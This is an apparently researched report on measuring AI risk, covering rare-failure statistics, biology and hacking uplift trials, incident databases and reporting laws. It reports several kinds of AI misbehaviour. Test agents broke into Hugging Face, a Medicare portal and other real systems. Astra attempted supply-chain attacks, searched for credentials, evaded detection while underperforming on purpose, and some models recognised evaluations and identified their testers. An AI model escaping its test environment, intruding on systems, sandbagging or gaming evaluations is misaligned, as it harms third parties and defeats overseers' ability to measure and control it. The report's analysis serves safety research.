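Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues in remarks quoted by Transformer that a fall from high rates to nearly zero on specific behaviours suggests "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI suppressing each known problem but leaving the underlying drive in place. OpenAI responds that it built several of the tests after Astra had finished training, and that it did not build training environments to target the decoy test. But it did penalise cheating during training, and it accepts that a zero on two planted decoys is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's result supports Greenblatt to some extent,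 since Astra often failed in a scenario that an outside body had designed.

### What a clean record allows

Testers often observe no failures at all. Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

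Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model never fails in n independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean runs are therefore consistent with any failure rate from zero to about 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million uses.

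Adding test runs lowers the upper bound on a failure rate slowly and at great expense. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than one in 100 million would take about 300 million runs without a failure. In December, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, where a median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 300 million runs would cost about $50 billion. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. This saves money on common behaviours, but showing with 95% confidence that a behaviour is rarer than a small rate p still takes about 3/p runs in which it never occurs.

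The same reasoning limits what testers can conclude when a model succeeds in every attempt. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. Twelve attempts are too few for the approximation, but solving the equation exactly shows that the true success rate could be as low as 78%.

The rule also applies only to the situations tested. Running one scenario a thousand times gives an upper bound on the failure rate in that scenario but almost no information about other scenarios. To bound the rate across real use, testers could instead run a thousand scenarios drawn at random from real use.

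### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A simple count of harmful answers loses information, because after a single try, a query that draws a harmful answer one time in 10,000 will usually look as safe as one that never does. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such small probabilities directly. They studied a narrow case, the chance that a model produces one particular token (a word or part of a word) on prompts from an artificial distribution. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, extended the idea to broader kinds of behaviour.

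Each test query has a failure probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can measure p by sampling many answers to the same query. When the unwanted answer is a fixed sentence, they can instead calculate p from the probability the model assigns to each successive word.

Much of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high p. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast Q(n), the level of p that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst one should have a failure probability of roughly Q(100,000). A test with 1,000 queries can't observe that level, so they extrapolate to it using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms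 that the theory allows. On that assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and so Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q by the same factor. In an invented example, the model fails one time in a million (10^−6) on the worst of 100 queries and one time in 10,000 (10^−4) on the worst of 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so the line predicts an exponent of 2.67 for 10,000 queries, or one failure in about 460 tries, and 1.78 for 100,000, or one in 60. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would very probably see nothing wrong,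 but somebody who sent 100,000 could expect them to include one that makes the model fail about once in 60 tries.

A failure can also become likely over many queries that each have only a small chance of causing one. The chance of at least one failure across a deployment is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i causes a failure. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is 63%.

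To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler model fitted to all the queries instead of just the extremes. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority probably missed by far more. Forecasts that are too low make a dangerous model look safe, and the method produced these in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

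In a smaller test that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of the instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. In another experiment, they varied the instructions given to a model, for instance by making it a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does during a long task.

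All these results assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, but real attackers adapt to what works. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, such as from 1,000 queries to a million, while deployed models process billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far, but in one application their forecasts were slightly too high, and the overestimate grew the further they extrapolated.

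Estimating p for agents can be expensive because it requires repeated sampling. At Zero Energy's $168 a run, 100 repetitions of each of 1,000 scenarios would cost almost $17 million. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning queries early if they are unlikely to be among the worst, which would reduce the cost.

Developers can also avoid extrapolating by measuring the chance of failure over a small number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

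### Replaying real work

Scenarios that testers write to provoke bad behaviour can't show how common it is in ordinary use. OpenAI tried to estimate this by simulating Astra's deployment on tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Graders looked for misaligned behaviour and rated its severity. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags at severity three or above across 54,218 tasks, and Sol received 73. Severity three means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

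Astra's rate was about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, with a 95% interval of one in 1,100 to one in 2,300 if the flags are independent. At that rate, 100 million similar tasks would produce about 63,000 serious flags. The replay detects behaviour that a 1,000-run test would often miss, without requiring assumptions about how rare behaviour is distributed. It can still miss rarer behaviour, since by the rule of three, something that never happened in 54,218 tasks could happen up to 5,500 times in 100 million.

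The halving applies only to serious flags. Milder flags were almost equally common for both models, according to the LessWrong post, and Socket reports that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers' and treats the result mainly as a signal about internal use.

### What biases the estimates

When testers don't draw out a model's full capability, they record fewer completed attacks as well as lower test scores. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent speed of progress. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to beat Zero Energy. It regards the results as a minimum, and Help Net Security reports that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. But the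 test was easier than a real attack because there were no human defenders and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Greater ability can increase or reduce misbehaviour. It makes attacks more likely to succeed, but a model that can solve a task by permitted means has less need for forbidden ones. The misbehaviour rate on tasks that are nearly impossible for today's models may therefore fall in the next generation even if the underlying tendency stays the same. Astra was also able to avoid detection when OpenAI pushed it to underperform deliberately in tests.

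Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for because the size of the error depends on which tests a model recognises, and the overall percentage doesn't show that. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. If a model recognises a random fifth of its tests and always behaves well in those, the measured failure rate would be four-fifths of the true one, which is a small error. But if it recognises exactly the fifth in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the measured rate would be zero.

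A model that suspects it is in a simulation might also behave worse, because it assumes nobody can get hurt. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. It has mixed evidence on whether the agents in the July runs believed they were in a fictional test. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes a case in which that belief would have been wrong. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

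More realistic tests would reduce this problem, but agents can investigate their surroundings. In April AISI described placing an open-source agent in an isolated test environment, with countermeasures to hide where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls for auditing methods that go beyond it.

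## Trials of how much AI helps people do dangerous things

Models misbehaving on their own are one danger, but many catastrophic scenarios, such as an engineered epidemic, also require a person to obtain materials, do physical work and decide what to try next. Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than under a stated baseline. Researchers measure it with randomised trials, like those used to test medicines.

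### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and an AI model. Both groups attempt a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as an attack. Because the groups differ in talent and experience only by chance, a large gap in their results is probably due to the model. The researchers register their measure of success in advance so that they can't later choose whichever measure shows the effect they expected.

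Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition, in which the model attempts the task without a person. They express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

If 25% of the AI group and 10% of the internet group succeed, U is 2.5. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, one lucky participant could make U infinite.

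The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. Comparing a new model with the internet alone measures what AI adds in total, but a company deciding on a release may want to know what the model adds to those already available. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. One warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline keeps moving and each increase looks small while the total grows large.

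A trial reflects real risk better than a benchmark does because the person has to ask a useful question, notice a wrong answer and act on a right one. But volunteers don't share an attacker's motive, and they stop after a fixed number of hours, whereas an attacker might persist for years. Volunteers also have it easier in some ways, because they get their materials from the researchers and don't have to work in secret. A trial covers only one route to harm, and as one of Paskov's interviewees pointed out, finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

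### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of hands-on biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

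Seventy-seven of the volunteers could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

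On other measures, the AI group did better at four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. But one significant result is weak evidence when researchers compare several tasks, both among all participants and among the regular attendees.

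Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit but measures something different.) Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

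The volunteers' accounts suggest why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group's opinion of the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. On one task the models often gave wrong technical details, which a novice may not know enough to catch. Volunteers who used AI more were no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

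### What nine successes can exclude

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 2% to 13% for their success rate, well below the planned 40.4%.

The result is a reason for reassurance, and it surprised people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 superforecasters and experts before the results were known. Their median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), concludes that AI-related biological risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. The forecasters, however, lowered their estimates of epidemic risk only slightly.

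The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, which is a reason not to be reassured by its result. A trial's power is the chance that it yields a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the share of people who succeeded from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial's power would have been only 36%. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the share to about 17%, the power would have been 73%. The results were also close enough that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

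Vaccaro and colleagues propose that safety trials should have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would cause concern. They give a five-fold uplift as an example. For a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 10.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. If p₁ is 6.6%, detecting a five-fold uplift takes about 45 people per group, and detecting a doubling takes about 440. Hong's trial was therefore large enough for the first purpose and much too small for the second. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers who find nothing to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. Hong's interval would pass with a five-fold limit and fail with a two-fold one.

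The appropriate limit depends on how many people might try. With the same 6.6% baseline, doubling the success rate among 1,000 would-be attackers adds about 66 successes, while increasing it five-fold among ten adds fewer than three.

Some researchers doubt that significance tests belong in this work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot of a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concludes that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and stop seeking statistical power. Hong's step-by-step records show the value of description, since they contain most of the evidence that AI helped. But a government may need a number to put into a risk estimate, and a description doesn't provide one.

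Neither approach provides much information about exceptional people. An attack needs only one capable person, and we can infer little about the best in a thousand from an average over 77 novices. Even without AI, five novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience was not much of a barrier for a few people once they had the materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

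### Larger effects at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models from much the same period and found a large uplift. Its 57 novices answered hard biology questions or did coding tasks related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Ten of the participants alternated between having AI and not having it, instead of being assigned at random.

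The tasks explain much of the contrast with Hong's trial. Zhang's novices worked on benchmark questions, which a model can often answer directly, and the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In a laboratory, an inexperienced person still has to do the physical work, even when the model's answer is correct. On the only benchmark in Zhang's study that showed no uplift, both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. This suggests that much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding information, although mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make that benchmark harder to interpret.

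The first results for hacking were closer to Hong's, even though hacking needs no laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of several steps. AI's effect on the rate of completing a whole chain was mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI.

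Refusals may have reduced the effect. Half of the AI users had at least one request refused, whereas Hong's volunteers used models without safety classifiers. In Zhang's study, about 90% of the AI users showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Trials with safeguards measure how much help an ordinary customer can get, while trials without them better indicate what someone could do if they stole the model or learned to evade its filters.

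### Out of date on publication

RAND published the hacking trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer AI agents had solved all of the same challenges, taking less than an hour on each and costing under $20 in total. The person running the agents needed no knowledge of hacking. The trial's participants had used chatbots for advice, whereas the agents did the work themselves. This shows that the trial's modest uplift no longer described the models people could buy. It doesn't show that the agents could break into a well-guarded company, because the challenges had no active defenders.

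A good argument for the AI-only condition is that researchers can repeat it in an afternoon when a new model appears, while repeating the human part means recruiting new volunteers. Hong's trial began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Four new leading models appeared while it was running, and the volunteers got access to two of them partway through, so the result doesn't show the effect of any single model.

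According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use for each release. For months at a time, nobody would know how much the latest model helps people do dangerous things. The author accepts this only where the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model's files.

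Developers can run shorter trials by asking people for a written plan instead of laboratory work. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with any human uplift trial. That trial had groups of eight to ten people and lasted up to two days. Anthropic ran two more trials for Mythos Preview in 2026. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the results, reports that participants in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. In June Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. Hong's novices were not well resourced, so their result is not evidence for or against that judgement.

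No one appears to have published a repeat of Hong's trial with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that 7% of the AI group would succeed in such a repeat, rising to 11% by 2030.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps between trials with a regression, an equation fitted to past results:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. Once researchers had estimated the βs from past trials, they could predict the uplift of a slightly updated model from its benchmark scores. They would run new trials occasionally to check the predictions, or when a prediction crossed a preset limit.

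Vaccaro and colleagues haven't fitted the equation, and there is very little data to fit it to. Only five of the nine entries in their review of trials on harmful tasks include a numerical uplift.

| Task | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|
| Draft a plan to acquire a bioweapon, first trial | 2.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| The same task, later trial | 1.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 1.7 (Sonnet 4), 2.5 (Opus 4) |
| Reconstruct a virus | 1.32 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 1.82 (Opus 4), 1.97 (Opus 4.5) |
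| Plan a biological attack | 0.94 |
| Research tasks for creating a biological threat | 1.15 |

An equation with five benchmarks could match five trials perfectly even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift. The measurements are also noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another on the same kind of task. That difference is bigger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Sonnet 4.

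A more serious problem is that benchmark scores alone can't account for the difference between Hong's and Zhang's results. The two trials used largely the same models, so the benchmark scores were similar, but the uplift ratio was 0.79 in one and more than three in the other. An equation that contains only benchmark scores would predict roughly the same uplift for both. Researchers could fit separate equations for laboratory work and computer work, but each would be based on even fewer trials.

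Predictions for much stronger models would be even less reliable, because they lie outside the range of the data. Suppose that uplift has been three times the benchmark score, so that a model scoring 80% gives a ratio of 2.4 (invented figures). No model can score above 100%, so the equation can never predict a ratio above 3, even if a model gave the five-fold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of a safety concern. Real uplift might also jump when a model overcomes the last obstacle in a chain, as happened when agents replaced chatbots in RAND's challenges.

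Researchers could test the method with little effort by recording the equation's prediction before the next large trial's results are known, as Parry and colleagues did with the forecasts for Hong's trial.

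## Records of incidents, misuse and near misses

Uplift trials measure what volunteers can do with AI in a controlled setting, while incident records cover what has gone wrong outside such settings, if somebody noticed and wrote it down. Most public records of AI incidents start from news reports and were not designed to measure how often harm occurs.

### How an event becomes a record

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which accepts submissions from anyone. Editors file each news article or court document as a "report" and write a short summary of the event, the "incident". *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to include a specific event if it caused harm or nearly did, and if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without AI. At least one source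 must support the essential facts, but the editors don't investigate whether an allegation is true.

An event counts as near harm if an outsider prevented the harm, as when a bank employee stops a transfer that a cloned voice persuaded someone to make. The rule usually excludes events in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed, such as a robot shutting down after detecting its own abnormal movement. By the same logic, the database would not record a request for help with a bioweapon if a developer's filter blocked it. The rule keeps out trivial errors, but it also discards evidence of how often a filter was the last barrier to harm.

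Editors add a second article or a later lawsuit about the same event to the existing incident as another report. Coordinated campaigns are harder to count because editors may treat a campaign as one incident and also create a separate record for an episode within it, if that episode is well documented and useful to find on its own. The total number of incidents therefore depends partly on editorial judgement.

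The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to identify and classify incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file to determine whether to merge them.

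The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. A scandal that produces new revelations for weeks could therefore appear several times. The OECD's overview also gives two different averages for incidents and hazards, about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another, or roughly 3,650 and 11,000 a year.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents by cause, type and severity, and it has covered 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Because the tracker adds no events of its own, a rise in both it and the AIID is only one piece of evidence.

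Severity is the most important field for catastrophic risk, and coders find it hard to agree on. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their severity ratings scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several language models agreed at least that closely with the consensus the two experts reached after discussion. This comparison probably favors the models, since a discussed consensus should contain fewer errors than one person's first rating. The sample is also very small, and the researchers plan a larger study.

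Most incidents in these databases are far from catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that around half of the incidents now reported to the AIID involve systems that generate video, voice or images, and that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A rising total is therefore mainly evidence about deepfakes and scams.

### What developers disclose and what the law requires

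Developers can detect misuse that never reaches the press, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe some of it in threat reports. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them.

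AI companies' threat reports contain details that no outsider could collect, but each company decides what to investigate and what to publish. If a company reports twice as many cases as the year before, its models may be attracting more criminals, or it may have hired more investigators. The reports also can't cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers, because the developer can't observe that use.

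A legal duty to report should take some of that choice away. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

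The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Two of the four categories, stolen model weights and loss of control, apply only if someone is injured or killed. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

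At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI agrees that the first three of the law's categories of reportable incident don't apply, and doubts that the fourth does. OpenAI had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It now wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

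California has not yet published a count of reported incidents. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must send summaries to the Governor and the Legislature, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. At the current reporting threshold, the first count may well be zero even if there have been many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The developers' summaries might reveal more than the incident reports, but the public doesn't see them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, argues that California needs to make sure enough information on serious incidents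 reaches the government.

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, will have to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". There appears to be no public count yet of incidents reported under either duty.

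### Counts and rates

The number of reports depends on three quantities, of which the databases measure none:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that somebody reports

Suppose that reports rise from 200 to 400 in a year while use rises from one billion sessions to four billion (invented figures). The number of reports doubles, but the rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per million sessions. If journalists also become twice as likely to report a given harm, the harm per session falls to a quarter of its earlier level, whereas if they become half as likely, the harm per session doesn't change.

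Aviation measures exposure in passenger miles, a denominator that AI incident counts lack. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths in air travel per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. For AI, only the developers know how much people use their closed models, and the passenger mile has no obvious equivalent because one session might be a request for a recipe and another a week of unsupervised programming. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

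The share of incidents that gets reported also changes. The OECD finds that AI incidents have recently attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the same data can look alarming or reassuring depending on which measure is charted. Definitions change as well. The AIID's revised guide of October 2026 specifies that a campaign and an episode within it may each have a record, which could raise the count without any additional harm.

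The danger to society depends on the total harm, so it can grow even when the incident rate falls. In the example above, reported incidents doubled even though each session became safer. The rate is the better guide to whether systems are improving, but the total is more useful for estimating how many serious attacks to expect next year, provided that the share of incidents that get reported hasn't changed.

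In January 2026, a team from a forecasting hackathon tried to predict the AIID's totals statistically. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, with an extra term for the surge that began around 2021. In its usual form the equation is

log(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × (years since 2021, or zero before then)

The constants b and c set the growth rate, so the expected total grows by a fixed percentage each year. The team gave recent years more weight, scaled up the incomplete latest year and ran many simulations to get a range. They predicted 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030, which is growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years.

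The researchers tested the method by fitting it to earlier years, predicting 2022 to 2024 and comparing the results with a simple extension of the recent average. The model wasn't more accurate every year, but it was much more accurate in 2024, when incidents surged. They then used the errors from this test to set how fast the forecast could grow and how wide its range should be, so the same three years can't be used to check the range. They presumably also chose the 2021 turning point with hindsight. They note that one person compiled half of the database's reports, so the forecast partly depends on how much time that person has. Without a forecast of how much AI will be used, even an elevenfold rise in incidents wouldn't show whether AI had become more dangerous per use.

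### Cybercrime losses

Financial losses avoid some of these problems, because a dollar means the same thing in every record. The cybercrime losses that the FBI records almost tripled from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, then roughly doubled by 2025. Losses were already growing quickly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the later doubling alone doesn't show that AI increased them.

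That comparison doesn't rule out that AI added to losses, since they might have levelled off without it. To measure AI's share, investigators would need to know which crimes involved AI and how many of those would have succeeded anyway. A fraudster who replaces a human caller with a cloned voice adds an AI crime to the record but may steal no more than before.

The total is also poorly suited to detecting catastrophic harm. It grew by an average of about $3.5 billion a year between 2022 and 2025. A single attack costing $1 billion, enough to count as catastrophic under California's law, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth unless somebody identified it separately.

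### Intrusions by agents under test

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly entered real systems during tests. No deaths or very large losses have been reported from these intrusions. They were security breaches, but also near misses for serious harm, because unsupervised agents had completed several of the steps that could lead to it.

| Case | When it happened | Scale | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
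|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Three organisations | The public, 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest |
| Google's case | May | One case | Confirmation in September | Three to five months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | One government portal | The Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start to OpenAI's finding |

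The delay was shortest when the victim noticed the intrusion. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. A legal deadline wouldn't necessarily have shortened the other delays. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company can fail to notice an intrusion for months without missing the deadline.

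Published capability measures had given some warning. By May, AISI's trend for hacking tasks had accelerated and Anthropic had restricted Mythos. Those measures showed that agents could break into real systems, but not how likely they were to leave their tests and try. No public indicator covered the strength of the test environments, which turned out to matter as much as the models. AISI counted its own agents' unsanctioned actions on the live internet only after they happened, also in July.

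Prompt reports of the earlier cases would have been the most useful warning. Anthropic's first intrusion, Google's case and the Medicare intrusion all happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became known only after it. A regulator who had heard about the first in April could have asked every developer to check its test environments in May. The delays also distort the trend, because the cases occurred over four months but look like a sudden outbreak between July and September when sorted by disclosure date.

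### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Like AI catastrophes, reactor meltdowns are too rare for regulators to estimate the risk by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, started in 1979 shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. For each near miss, its analysts calculate the probability that the reactor core would have suffered severe damage, given what had already failed.

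They start from a risk model of the plant, which lists the sequences of failures that could end in a damaged core. They map the observed failures onto these sequences, NRC documents explain, which in effect sets the probability of each of those failures to 1. Everything else keeps its usual failure probability. Suppose that a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. Severe damage now requires the second generator to fail as well (1 in 100) and the operators to fail to restore power in time (1 in 50). With these invented figures,

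P(core damage | what had failed) = 1 × 1 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

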